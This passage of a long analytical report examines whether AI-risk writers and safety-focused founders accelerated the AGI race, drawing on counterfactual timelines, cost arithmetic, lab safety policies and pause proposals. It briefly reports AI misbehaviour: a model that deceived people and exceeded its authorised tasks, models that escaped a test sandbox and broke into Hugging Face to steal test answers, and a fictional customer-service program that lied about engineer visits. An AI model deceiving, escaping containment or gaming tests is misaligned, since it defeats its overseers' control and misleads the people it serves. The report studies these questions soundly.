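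Once OpenAI had built GPT-3, others followed quickly. *AI Trends in Depth* (2024) reports Stanford University's count of foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks: 2 in 2020, 9 in 2021, 32 in 2022 and 149 in 2023. These figures show that many companies could build such models, but nearly all of those companies had seen GPT-3 first. That weakens the argument, which people base on figures like these, that anyone could have done what OpenAI did.

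Google also held back its chatbots. It described Meena in January 2020 and the stronger LaMDA in May 2021, but let the public try LaMDA only in limited tests. A chatbot could embarrass the company by making things up, and might draw people away from its search advertisements if it worked. Google announced its own public chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Without that release, it might have waited for years.

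Someone else might have pushed the race forward. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google in 2021 with a colleague, frustrated that it wouldn't release their chatbot. They founded Character.AI and opened their own chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Meta released Galactica, a model for scientists, two weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew it after three days because it invented facts. So a chatbot boom could have started in several places by 2023. But both companies could learn from OpenAI's GPT-3, so these examples are better evidence of what would have happened without ChatGPT than without OpenAI.

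### A quiet world

The fullest attempt to imagine a world without the early AI risk writers is *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, which the policy researcher David Manheim posted on LessWrong in October 2025. In his story, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and Hinton never worries about AI. Nobody outside science fiction takes AGI seriously, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist.

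In a world without the idea of AI as humanity's rescuer, AlexNet still happens. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories do most of the research, but they buy the chips years later than they did in our world. The transformer still comes out of machine translation. The first very large language models appear in 2021 as a dull cloud service, with quality somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Customers use them to answer complaints and negotiate with suppliers. Nobody spends much on training them with human preferences, and nobody calls them general.

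By 2023 some hobbyists have found that much bigger training runs work much better, but they can't afford to go further. Over the next couple of years the large companies quietly copy them. The first serious failures come in 2025. A telephone company rewards its customer-service program for closing complaints quickly, and the program learns to tell people that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. The company apologises and buys better dashboards from its suppliers. By 2027 the large companies are spending billions on models and running them on much better chips than anyone had in 2024. By 2028 AI has nearly caught up with the pace of *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very fast progress, and people start to worry about safety when it is probably too late.

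Manheim's answer is that the race would still have happened, but would have started late and sped up near the end. For most of his story, the companies are competing to sell office software, which isn't an AGI race by this report's definition.

He says the story isn't evidence. He wrote it to counter another story he thinks people accept without noticing, in which AI would have developed more slowly without the worried founders, leaving more time to make it safe. His story does this well by showing that progress can come later and still be fast, which is the overhang argument again, and that extra years are worth little if nobody uses them to work on alignment.

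But the late sprint depends on some convenient assumptions. In Manheim's world, European regulators and trouble during the pandemic push ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, into licensing its technology to several other firms. Chip production can then grow quickly just when the companies need it. Nothing about Yudkowsky's absence would cause the licensing. One reader said the timeline seemed to need more than one point of divergence from ours.

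Manheim's counterfactual also removes more than the early writers. Hassabis wanted to build AI before there were any writers on AI risk for him to read, so DeepMind might well have existed without Yudkowsky, perhaps with less money and a few years later.

### Six to twelve months

A reader who replied to Manheim imagined a world missing only Yudkowsky, Bostrom and anyone who would have directly replaced them. The reader thought it most likely that by 2025 this world would look a lot like ours, with AI progress perhaps six months to a year behind. In this scenario, different people and companies would be leading, and fewer of them would think about doom or alignment.

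The argument was that the idea of thinking machines was already "in the groundwater". Introductory philosophy classes discussed it, Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and everyone in computing knew that chips kept getting faster. As neural networks improved, somebody would have tried to win at Go or build a better chatbot. Yudkowsky introduced founders to funders, but the reader compared this to a catalyst speeding up a reaction that would have happened anyway.

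Manheim answered that people who say the race would have happened anyway treat technology as predetermined. He pointed out that solar power languished for a couple of decades after the 1970s, when the excitement and market pressure went away. He also doubted that Microsoft and Facebook, with their own goals and incentives, would have concentrated on language models if they had led AI.

The solar example is a good warning that a technology can be possible and useful but still neglected. It is less like AI than it looks, though, because solar panels had to compete with cheap coal and gas, while neural networks were already earning money for Google and Facebook in the 2010s. Someone else in the discussion thought that a companion app like Replika might have arrived at large language models anyway, because users would start asking their AI companions to write essays and check homework, and the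 company would need bigger models to do this.

As a guess about how far behind that world would be by 2025, after some years of catching up, the reader's figure is reasonable.

### Five years, or a decade

Higher estimates come from people who helped to build the movement. When Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who run LessWrong, closed their shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk, they published some of their internal messages as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023). Habryka wrote that ideas about alignment, together with the rationalists and effective altruists, had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He was quite uncertain, but it seemed to him that "we had a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines".

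He had two main reasons. Hearing about the risk seemed to have made people race towards AGI instead of hesitating, and people who worried about AGI had done a very large share of the work towards it. He saw a weakness in the second reason, because the movement attracts clever people open to strange ideas, who might have been good at building AI even if they had never heard of alignment.

A commenter under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* had heard part of a conversation with Habryka and thought that by "quite large" he meant perhaps more than a decade. The commenter couldn't see how the effect could be that large. Companies with a vision of AGI might make expensive training runs respectable ten years early, but chips would keep improving without them, and more and more people would be able to afford to try. The commenter concluded that the movement had mainly changed the start date.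 Even if our world had a ten-year head start, the commenter expected a world without the movement to reach AGI less than four years after ours.

The reply, probably from Habryka, called an expected speed-up of a decade "quite extreme" and gave about a 3 percent chance that people close to the rationalists had sped up AGI development by more than that. Another commenter was "very angry about what happened" and estimated the speed-up at around five years. A third had thought people meant 10 to 40 years, was surprised by the lower number, and wasn't sure that five more years would be worth giving up everything LessWrong had done to explain the alignment problem.

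None of these figures, which range from six months to forty years, comes from a quantitative model. Nobody wrote down how many researchers the movement had added, how much money it had moved or how fast others would have replaced them. The figures also don't all measure the same thing, so a ten-year effect on when the race began is compatible with a four-year effect on when it ends.

In 2026 two people on LessWrong approached the question by debating how much the safety community had contributed to AI capabilities. One argued that safety researchers were a small fraction of the people making AI more capable. The other replied that OpenAI and Anthropic alone accounted for a huge part of the past decade's progress, and that both were closely tied to safety researchers. The first agreed that the community had supplied a much larger share of the people who took AGI seriously early on, and had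 therefore ended up helping to create the companies. The other answered that helping to create the companies should then count as capabilities work too, which would make the community's share very significant.

That seems like a fair way to count contributions, but a group's share of the work doesn't measure how much it sped up the race. If safety-minded people did 30 percent of the work but others would have replaced them within a month, they hardly changed the timing. They may have changed it by years with only 5 percent of the work if that part persuaded everybody else to start.

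Commenters had a similar dispute about *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by an employee of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). One suggested that if the three companies count as results of the movement's recruiting, the recruiting has probably done more harm than good. A defender doubted that the speed-up was large enough that avoiding it would have gained much useful time, but nobody estimated its size.

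### How long would cheaper chips have taken?

Both the 2023 commenter and the person who replied assumed that chips would eventually get cheap enough for someone to try. We can calculate how long that would have taken for GPT-3, though this answers only a small part of the question.

Voronoi's *The Training Costs of AI Models Over Time*, which repeats figures from Stanford's AI Index, puts the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at $4.3 million, roughly what it would have cost to rent the computing. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates a hardware cost of $4 million for GPT-3's whole development, including experiments.

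Suppose that OpenAI had never existed and that nobody else would risk more than $1 million on predicting the next word. Cottier and colleagues use an Epoch AI estimate that the computing a dollar buys grows by about 38% a year (0.14 orders of magnitude).

1. The price has to fall by a factor of 4.3.
2. After *t* years it has fallen by a factor of 1.38 multiplied by itself *t* times.
3. So *t* is log(4.3) divided by log(1.38), or about 4.5 years.

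GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, so a training run of the same size would have fit within the budget around the end of 2024. Given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's rate, the delay could have been about 3.5 to 6.4 years.

Epoch AI's newer figure, for chips sold since 2023, is 49 percent a year. This table shows the wait at both rates for three budgets. The smallest budget is about what Meta's RoBERTa Large cost to train in 2019.

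| Most that anyone will spend | Wait at 38% a year | Wait at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 4.5 years | 3.7 years |
| $430,000 | 7.1 years | 5.8 years |
| $160,000 | 10.2 years | 8.3 years |

The slower rate suits a world without OpenAI better, because the newer one comes from the boom that followed ChatGPT. OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3, provides a rough check on the slower rate. Meta trained it about two years after the original, and its logbook implies a cost of about $2 million, close to the $2.3 million that the slower rate predicts.

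Somebody who knew the training method, wanted to use it and had $1 million for computing would have had to wait at most about four and a half years for computing to become cheap enough, even if budgets had stayed flat and nobody had found a better method.

Algorithms also improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Together with cheaper chips, that cuts the wait for a buyer with a $1 million budget to about thirteen months. But researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic found some of those improvements, so there would have been fewer without those labs. The wait would probably have been between one year and four and a half.

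The same arithmetic can test Manheim's story, in which a model like GPT-4 costs several million dollars in 2026 instead of a hundred million or more. Four years of falling chip prices would cut $100 million to about $28 million. To reach $4 million, the engineers working quietly in his story would also have to improve their algorithms about half as fast as people did in our world. That is possible, but AI development at that pace wouldn't be very quiet.

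The calculation leaves out several costs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) warns that figures of this kind use a chip's theoretical peak performance and its purchase price, without electricity or cooling. Salaries also don't fall when chips get cheaper. Cottier and colleagues found that research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing four large models, including GPT-3. That suggests GPT-3's staff cost roughly $2 million to $4 million, so nobody with a total budget of $1 million could have developed it from scratch, however cheap chips became.

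More importantly, it assumes that money was the obstacle. It was for a start-up or a university, but in 2013 Google had paid ten times the cost of GPT-3 for three researchers. Google could have trained such a model whenever it liked, but didn't believe it was worth the trouble. Price trends can't show when Google would have changed its mind. Cheaper chips would still have let more people train such a model without Google's permission, and by the late 2020s there would have been many of them. This makes delays of several decades very hard to believe.

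### "Someone else would have done it"

Suppose that the race really would have happened anyway. Does that excuse the people who started it?

Each company can say that its rivals would have built AGI without it, and each may be right. Suppose, using invented dates, that three companies would reach AGI at the start of 2030, in the middle of 2030 and at the start of 2031, and that the fastest other company would reach it in 2034. Removing the leader alone would delay AGI by six months, and removing either of the others alone wouldn't delay it. These separate effects add up to six months, but removing all three companies would delay AGI by four years.

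So three excuses can all be true and still leave nobody taking responsibility for a four-year effect. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a simpler case, in which two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether the man died, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody killed him. Parfit's answer was that we should also ask what a group of people does together. That is the right question to ask about a movement, and it is why adding up estimates for single companies, such as the three to five months for Anthropic, doesn't give an estimate for the whole movement.

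The excuse also requires that someone else would have acted even if you hadn't. OpenAI can point to DeepMind, which existed first, and Anthropic can point to OpenAI. But DeepMind can't point to OpenAI, whose founders started it because they were afraid of DeepMind and Google. The excuses therefore all ultimately depend on companies outside this group, such as Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu, and Google before it bought DeepMind. Those companies were certainly going to build better AI, but the evidence doesn't settle whether they would have tried for AGI, or how soon.

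One forum commenter called AI development "a robust, agent-agnostic process" with an unlimited supply of researchers, laboratories and chips, so that closing DeepMind and OpenAI would change little. That may be nearly true today, but it wasn't in 2010, when very few people were willing to say "AGI" in front of an investor. Even if inevitability excuses someone who joins a leading company in 2026, it may not excuse someone who founded one in 2010.

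If someone else would have built the same thing three years later, the person who built it is still responsible for its arriving three years sooner. The fact that others would build it isn't a reason to build it oneself. To justify joining the race, a founder who thinks AGI may kill everyone must also believe that the world is better off with their company in it than with the one that would have taken its place.

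The early writers could use the same excuse, because Good and Moravec had described superhuman machines before them, and Bill Joy gave his own warning in 2000. But if others would have spread the idea of AGI without them, others might have spread the warning too. The early writers would then deserve less blame for the race and less credit for the work on alignment.

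## Did founders who feared AI make the race safer?

Even if the early writing on AI risk did bring the race forward, it may also have changed who is leading it. One defence of that writing is that somebody was always going to lead the race, and it is better to have people who thought about extinction before they started. Otherwise, the leader might have been a hedge fund, an advertising business or one of the unworried companies in Manheim's story.

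The most complete argument that they did comes from an interested party, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what happens inside them, and whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. Because the odds aren't fixed, in his view, a careful company can lower the risk from its own models. He thinks Anthropic also lowers the risk from other companies' models, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

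Amodei also expects well-directed AI systems to be among our best defenses against AI that others build carelessly. He makes this remedy claim more plainly here than Anthropic did in its founding rationale. He denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, so he does want to beat China. He acknowledges that a leading company has more influence, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

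The defence is strongest for a founder who would have built AI anyway and whom the warnings made more careful. Hassabis may be one. Amodei now describes himself similarly, saying he went into AI in 2014 to speed up medical research and quickly came to see the risks, though he had argued with Yudkowsky about superintelligence in 2013. The defence is weakest for OpenAI, which Musk and Altman founded because they feared Google. If fear created the company, everything it did counts as an effect of that fear, including speeding up the race.

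### Safety policies

We can't observe the companies that would have led the race if founders who feared AI had stayed out of it. The closest comparisons are Meta, whose founder Mark Zuckerberg never shared that fear, and the parts of Google outside DeepMind.

AI companies published their safety policies in the order Amodei's theory predicts. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy described the dangerous abilities the company would test for and the safeguards it would need before going further. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and DeepMind followed in May 2024. Meta did not publish one until February 2025, after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul.

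Since then the differences have narrowed. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta took part in a trial assessment of whether AI agents inside AI companies might go rogue, according to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In September 2026 the White House got technology companies to sign a voluntary accord on superintelligence, with internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia at the meeting beside OpenAI and Anthropic. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". Amodei could argue that the worried companies had raised the others' standards. Or perhaps a company doesn't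 need a frightened founder to agree to terms like these.

The policies have also become looser in places. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's third version contains soft commitments and aspirations but no hard commitments. If other companies copy Anthropic's good practices, they may copy its looser commitments too. Safety teams haven't always lasted either. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team for aligning superintelligence, but it dissolved the team within a year.

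The history of chatbots weakens the case that founders who feared AI made the race safer. Google held back its chatbots for commercial reasons, and OpenAI, which was founded partly out of fear of AI, ended that caution. Commercial caution slowed the race more in those years than fear of extinction did.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who runs safety at the company, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks they had authorised.

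This is the best evidence for the defence from OpenAI. The company gave up a release in the middle of a close race because its own tests found a fault that alignment researchers had worried about for years. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Meta withdrew its Galactica model for a similar reason, and nobody attributed that to Zuckerberg fearing extinction. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

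Another incident that summer was a harder test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that, by Altman's account, the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. But some outside experts thought the incident might have reached the level that OpenAI's policy calls "critical", at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote a week later that OpenAI had not confirmed whether the incident reached that level. Such a promise is much weaker if the company decides in private when it applies.

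### "How do we win?"

The defence also assumes that the people who worry will win arguments inside their own companies. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise the company on policy and ethics. According to the *New Yorker*'s account, which Alexander quotes, Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avoid a catastrophic arms race. He suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO to make sure people used the technology safely.

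Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman couldn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors. Whatever Hedley said, Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

This was probably the easiest time to try for an agreement. Only a few laboratories were aiming at AGI, and a pact between OpenAI and DeepMind would have covered most of the serious effort. But OpenAI's founders were telling one another that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, which made him an unlikely partner.

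The story rests on Hedley's memory, and an executive who asks how to win hasn't necessarily rejected cooperation. Brockman's email about everyone dying and the draft of OpenAI's charter, both from early 2018, suggest that OpenAI's leaders had not rejected it. Still, Alexander describes a long struggle between Amodei's safety faction and Brockman's business faction, which Brockman usually won. The worried people inside OpenAI did not bring about the coalition, and their defeat eventually led Amodei to leave and start another competitor.

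### The calls to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the leading companies find a coordinated way to stop developing AI. The company thought the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. Companies would need to verify that their rivals had stopped and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. Anthropic argued that without a way to verify this, a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. The same week, OpenAI argued instead that democratic governments should make the rules and that no single company should decide the pace.

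By the end of July, the positions of OpenAI and Anthropic had moved closer. "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures from employees of leading laboratories and says that both companies endorsed the statement. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

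This is roughly what we would expect if the defence were right. When the danger seemed close, people near the top of the companies recognised it and said so together, which is hard to imagine oil or tobacco companies doing. But Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, which suggests that working on powerful models can worry people even at a company whose founder isn't worried.

The statement didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later, not to pause now. Some state lawmakers thought this was too slow. In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026) in early September, the lawmakers behind what they called the country's three strongest state laws on frontier AI asked the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately.

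Eight days later Amodei published a plan of his own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
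3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. The second step depended on its rivals and probably the government, and the third on China. Within three weeks, President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), though Amodei welcomed a new hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents.

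Amodei also wrote that he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He may be right about the earlier models, and his explanation is consistent with his old argument for building bigger ones, but he came to favor slowing down after his company had caught up with OpenAI.

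### Why the offer is cheap

An offer to slow down if everyone else does is weak evidence of what a chief executive wants. One chief executive might want the whole industry to stop and race only because the others do. Another might most want to win alone, and would keep going in secret if the others stopped. As long as their rivals are racing, both have reason to race too. Both also have reason to call for a coordinated slowdown, because it makes them look responsible and requires almost nothing of them until somebody accepts.

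The reluctant executive is in a trust dilemma, while the eager one is in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, but their public behaviour so far fits either dilemma.

We also can't compare how the safety-minded founders did with how the racers did, because they were often the same people. Amodei brought Hedley to OpenAI and also drove the growth of its models. Brockman wrote the email about everyone dying and asked how to win. Altman says he has talked to the White House about the need to slow AI down, while his company keeps releasing stronger models.

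### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced two steps Anthropic would take alone. It had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help make later models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the training delay let Anthropic move staff to security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

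These steps are better evidence than the offers because Anthropic took them without waiting for anyone else. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, and six weeks could be a good part of Anthropic's lead.

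The 14 days are less impressive, since Amodei recommended in the same essay that the law require 60 to 90. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, could hardly find words for how inadequate he thought the 14 days were. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would take us to the point where nobody could stop the machines, in which case six waits of 14 days would give humanity 84 more days.

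Even this figure is generous, as Häggström knows, because it assumes that no progress happens during the wait. Anthropic's researchers will still have the previous model. If the new model would make their research *k* times as fast, a wait of *w* days costs them *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days of progress:

| How much the new model speeds up research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
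| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

For comparison, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That speedup comes from all the AI help so far, so a single new model that doubled the speed again would be a big jump. With a more ordinary improvement, Anthropic gives up two or three days per model. However, Anthropic gives up the most time when each model speeds up research enormously, which is the runaway process the rule is supposed to prevent. Amodei has also said that the wait may get longer.

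Anthropic was going public that same month. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) had already pointed to the offering in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He believes Amodei's fear is genuine but says it comes second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubted that embedded evaluators would do much good. He argued that banks accept resident supervisors because the government makes them, whereas evaluators who work inside Anthropic for a fraction of an Anthropic salary will eventually apply for a job there.

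### No plan yet

Karpf's prediction hasn't come true so far. METR, the evaluator Anthropic had chosen, published an unflattering review in October 2026. It examined the company's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of a catastrophe caused by its models having the wrong goals. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mostly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

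This is central to the defence because, if weak models are the main reason for the low risk, a careless company with equally weak models would have been about as safe. That protection also fades as models improve, and Anthropic is working hard to improve its models.

Anthropic was frank about its lapses in its own report. Mowshowitz goes through them in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. A company with no interest in the danger might not have looked for these mistakes or disclosed them, but they still happened at the company with perhaps the strongest reputation for care.

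The previous month, Jacob Coxon had resigned after three years as a researcher at Anthropic, saying that the laboratories were gambling with our lives. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached 100 million people. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Sam Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

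Defenders can fairly say they promised this. A company full of people who fear AI contains people who will warn the public about it, and some of them can do so without resigning. But defenders also promised competence. Hubinger's team is supposed to be the reason for preferring Anthropic to a company that doesn't care, and he says it isn't clearly on track. Perhaps nobody else is either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks a company can be the best available and still not be good enough.

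### What a reluctant racer would do

In the autumn of 2026, people who share these fears argued about whether a worried company should stop. Alexander wrote against a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". If cooperation fails, he wants the good companies to keep open the option of building powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible and using the lead to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that this is the same plan as openly racing, in a kinder tone. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) reduces both to the thought that "we are the good guys" and so should get there first. Alexander replied that his first choice is a pause by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment (quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace,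 2026).

We can use this ranking to check whether a racer is reluctant or eager. A reluctant racer should work hard for the first two options and make real sacrifices to get them, while an eager one will keep finding reasons to put them off.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who once urged DeepMind to catch up with OpenAI's language models, proposes an experiment in which one leading company stops its capabilities research, sets the terms of the pause itself, and moves the staff to alignment and products. If its rivals don't pause too, it resumes the research. The company would lose some of its lead but stay in the race, and its rivals would have a chance to show whether they meant what they signed in July. Irving warns that companies seldom act on evidence as ambiguous as a rival's response to a pause. Even so, a company that truly wants everyone to stop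 should find the experiment attractive.

We also learn more from proposals that would reduce a company's advantage than from ones that protect it. A freeze benefits whoever is ahead, and Karpf complains that Amodei's suggestions all happen to benefit Anthropic. Amodei now says that a federal safety law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. But according to Mowshowitz, an Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October would have overridden so much state law that it might have been worse than nothing. When Congress considers a real bill, we will learn something from which version Anthropic's lobbyists support.

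A sincere company could also say in advance what would make it stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely, but a company can easily put off reaching that conclusion. A published test result would be harder to dismiss, especially if METR or another outsider ran the test.

Amodei has said that Anthropic will put off its training run again if he isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January 2027. If the company does wait, with shareholders watching and a rival already selling a stronger model, it will be hard to argue that the fear is insincere.

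## What do the early writers say of their own influence?

The people who first wrote about the dangers of AI, and those who funded them, have had at least ten years to see the effects of that work. Most have discussed those effects publicly, usually on podcasts or in comment threads. They disagree about what went wrong, and few say they caused it.

### Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky blames OpenAI, and Elon Musk above all. In 2025, according to Big Think, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that the day OpenAI launched was "the day I realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive this". In a 2021 Twitter argument about the social status of billionaires, he wrote that the launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that whatever else its founders had done was "a rounding error" by comparison.

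The two statements agree, but both come years after OpenAI's launch in December 2015, so hindsight may have influenced them. Yudkowsky didn't publish "Death with Dignity", the essay in which he gives up on humanity solving alignment in time, until April 2022. He may have only begun to lose hope when OpenAI launched, and now remember that as the day he lost it.

In 2021 Yudkowsky complained that OpenAI had ruined a "nascent spirit of cooperation". In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion of his tweet, several people asked what this cooperation had consisted of. One doubted that it would have survived the next six years even without OpenAI. Another agreed with Yudkowsky that two leading laboratories are much harder to coordinate than one, but thought more would plausibly have appeared anyway. Cooperation was also easier before OpenAI because there was only one serious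 contender.

Months before the launch, Altman held a dinner in Menlo Park, California, to discuss starting a laboratory. According to one reader's chronology, the guests included Musk, Brockman, Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. At least two of them had already thought hard about the dangers. A LessWrong commenter who shares Yudkowsky's view of the launch was therefore wrong to say that Musk had been determined to act before talking to anyone. But the chronology lists nobody from MIRI, so Yudkowsky could fairly complain that the founders had asked the wrong people.

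Yudkowsky held that the part OpenAI's founders played in its launch outweighs everything else they ever did. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that year that the same reasoning applies to others. If the launch was that harmful, then even a small part in making AI safety popular would outweigh all the good the movement had done. Altman has called Yudkowsky's own part "critical". Yudkowsky has harshly criticised his younger self for wanting to rush to superintelligence, but the mistake he analysed at length was believing that greater intelligence would make machines kinder, not misjudging what ambitious people would do after reading him.

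Yudkowsky is much gentler about DeepMind, although his institute, MIRI, had helped it find its first investor. In October 2021 a former MIRI researcher recalled MIRI's leaders telling her that DeepMind wouldn't stop dangerous research even if given good reasons. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't remember saying this and that it didn't sound like him, though he admitted that his autobiographical memory is bad. He called Hassabis "more clueful than many", though the two didn't fully agree, and thought even better of Shane Legg, but had the impression that Legg wasn't in charge.

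In the Klein interview he also blamed the profit motive. He said people used to assure him that developers would keep a superintelligence in a box with no internet connection until they were sure it was nice. In practice, he said, companies train AI on the internet from the start and build systems that push hard at difficult problems, because easygoing ones make less money. Holo's *Early AI Doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Still Sounding the Alarm* (2025) quotes him as saying that the companies are spending $500 billion on data centres to sell employers $2,000-a-month subscriptions that replace workers, not to sell subscriptions at $20 a month.

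This explanation is more convincing than the one about Musk, but it implies that OpenAI's launch mattered less. If there is that much money in replacing workers, other companies would eventually have pursued it without OpenAI.

Yudkowsky's current work is the clearest sign of what he would do differently. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, who has led MIRI with him, ask the public to help stop anyone from building superintelligence. Ethics Unwrapped, a site at the University of Texas, quotes their view that its creation "can still be prevented". Their appeal is more hopeful than "Death with Dignity" and the opposite of his plan in 1999. The Ezra Klein Show's list of questions for the episode includes why he thinks he hasn't persuaded more people. If Altman is telling the truth, Yudkowsky did persuade some very capable people that AGI mattered, but he didn't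 persuade them not to build it.

### Bostrom

Bostrom regretted having focused exclusively on the risks, according to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on a 2023 interview with him. This is nearly the opposite of the regret his critics would like to hear. He worries that the warnings could frighten humanity into never building AGI. In the interview, he said that this would be tragic and that there was now a small chance of it happening.

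That description of Bostrom's career fits *Superintelligence*, the book that made him famous, but not his earlier views. In 2002 he called an early superintelligence desirable, and in 2003 he wanted one "as soon as possible". Most people know him only from the book, and he may have come to remember his career through it too.

His more recent work is closer to the early papers. *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, an interview article, describes a paper in which he argues that a small chance of AI killing everyone might be worth taking, because everyone now alive will otherwise die and advanced AI might free humanity from "its universal death sentence". In 2002 he had put far more weight on future generations, who lose everything if the gamble fails. But the practical advice is similar, since both arguments imply that delay does great harm.

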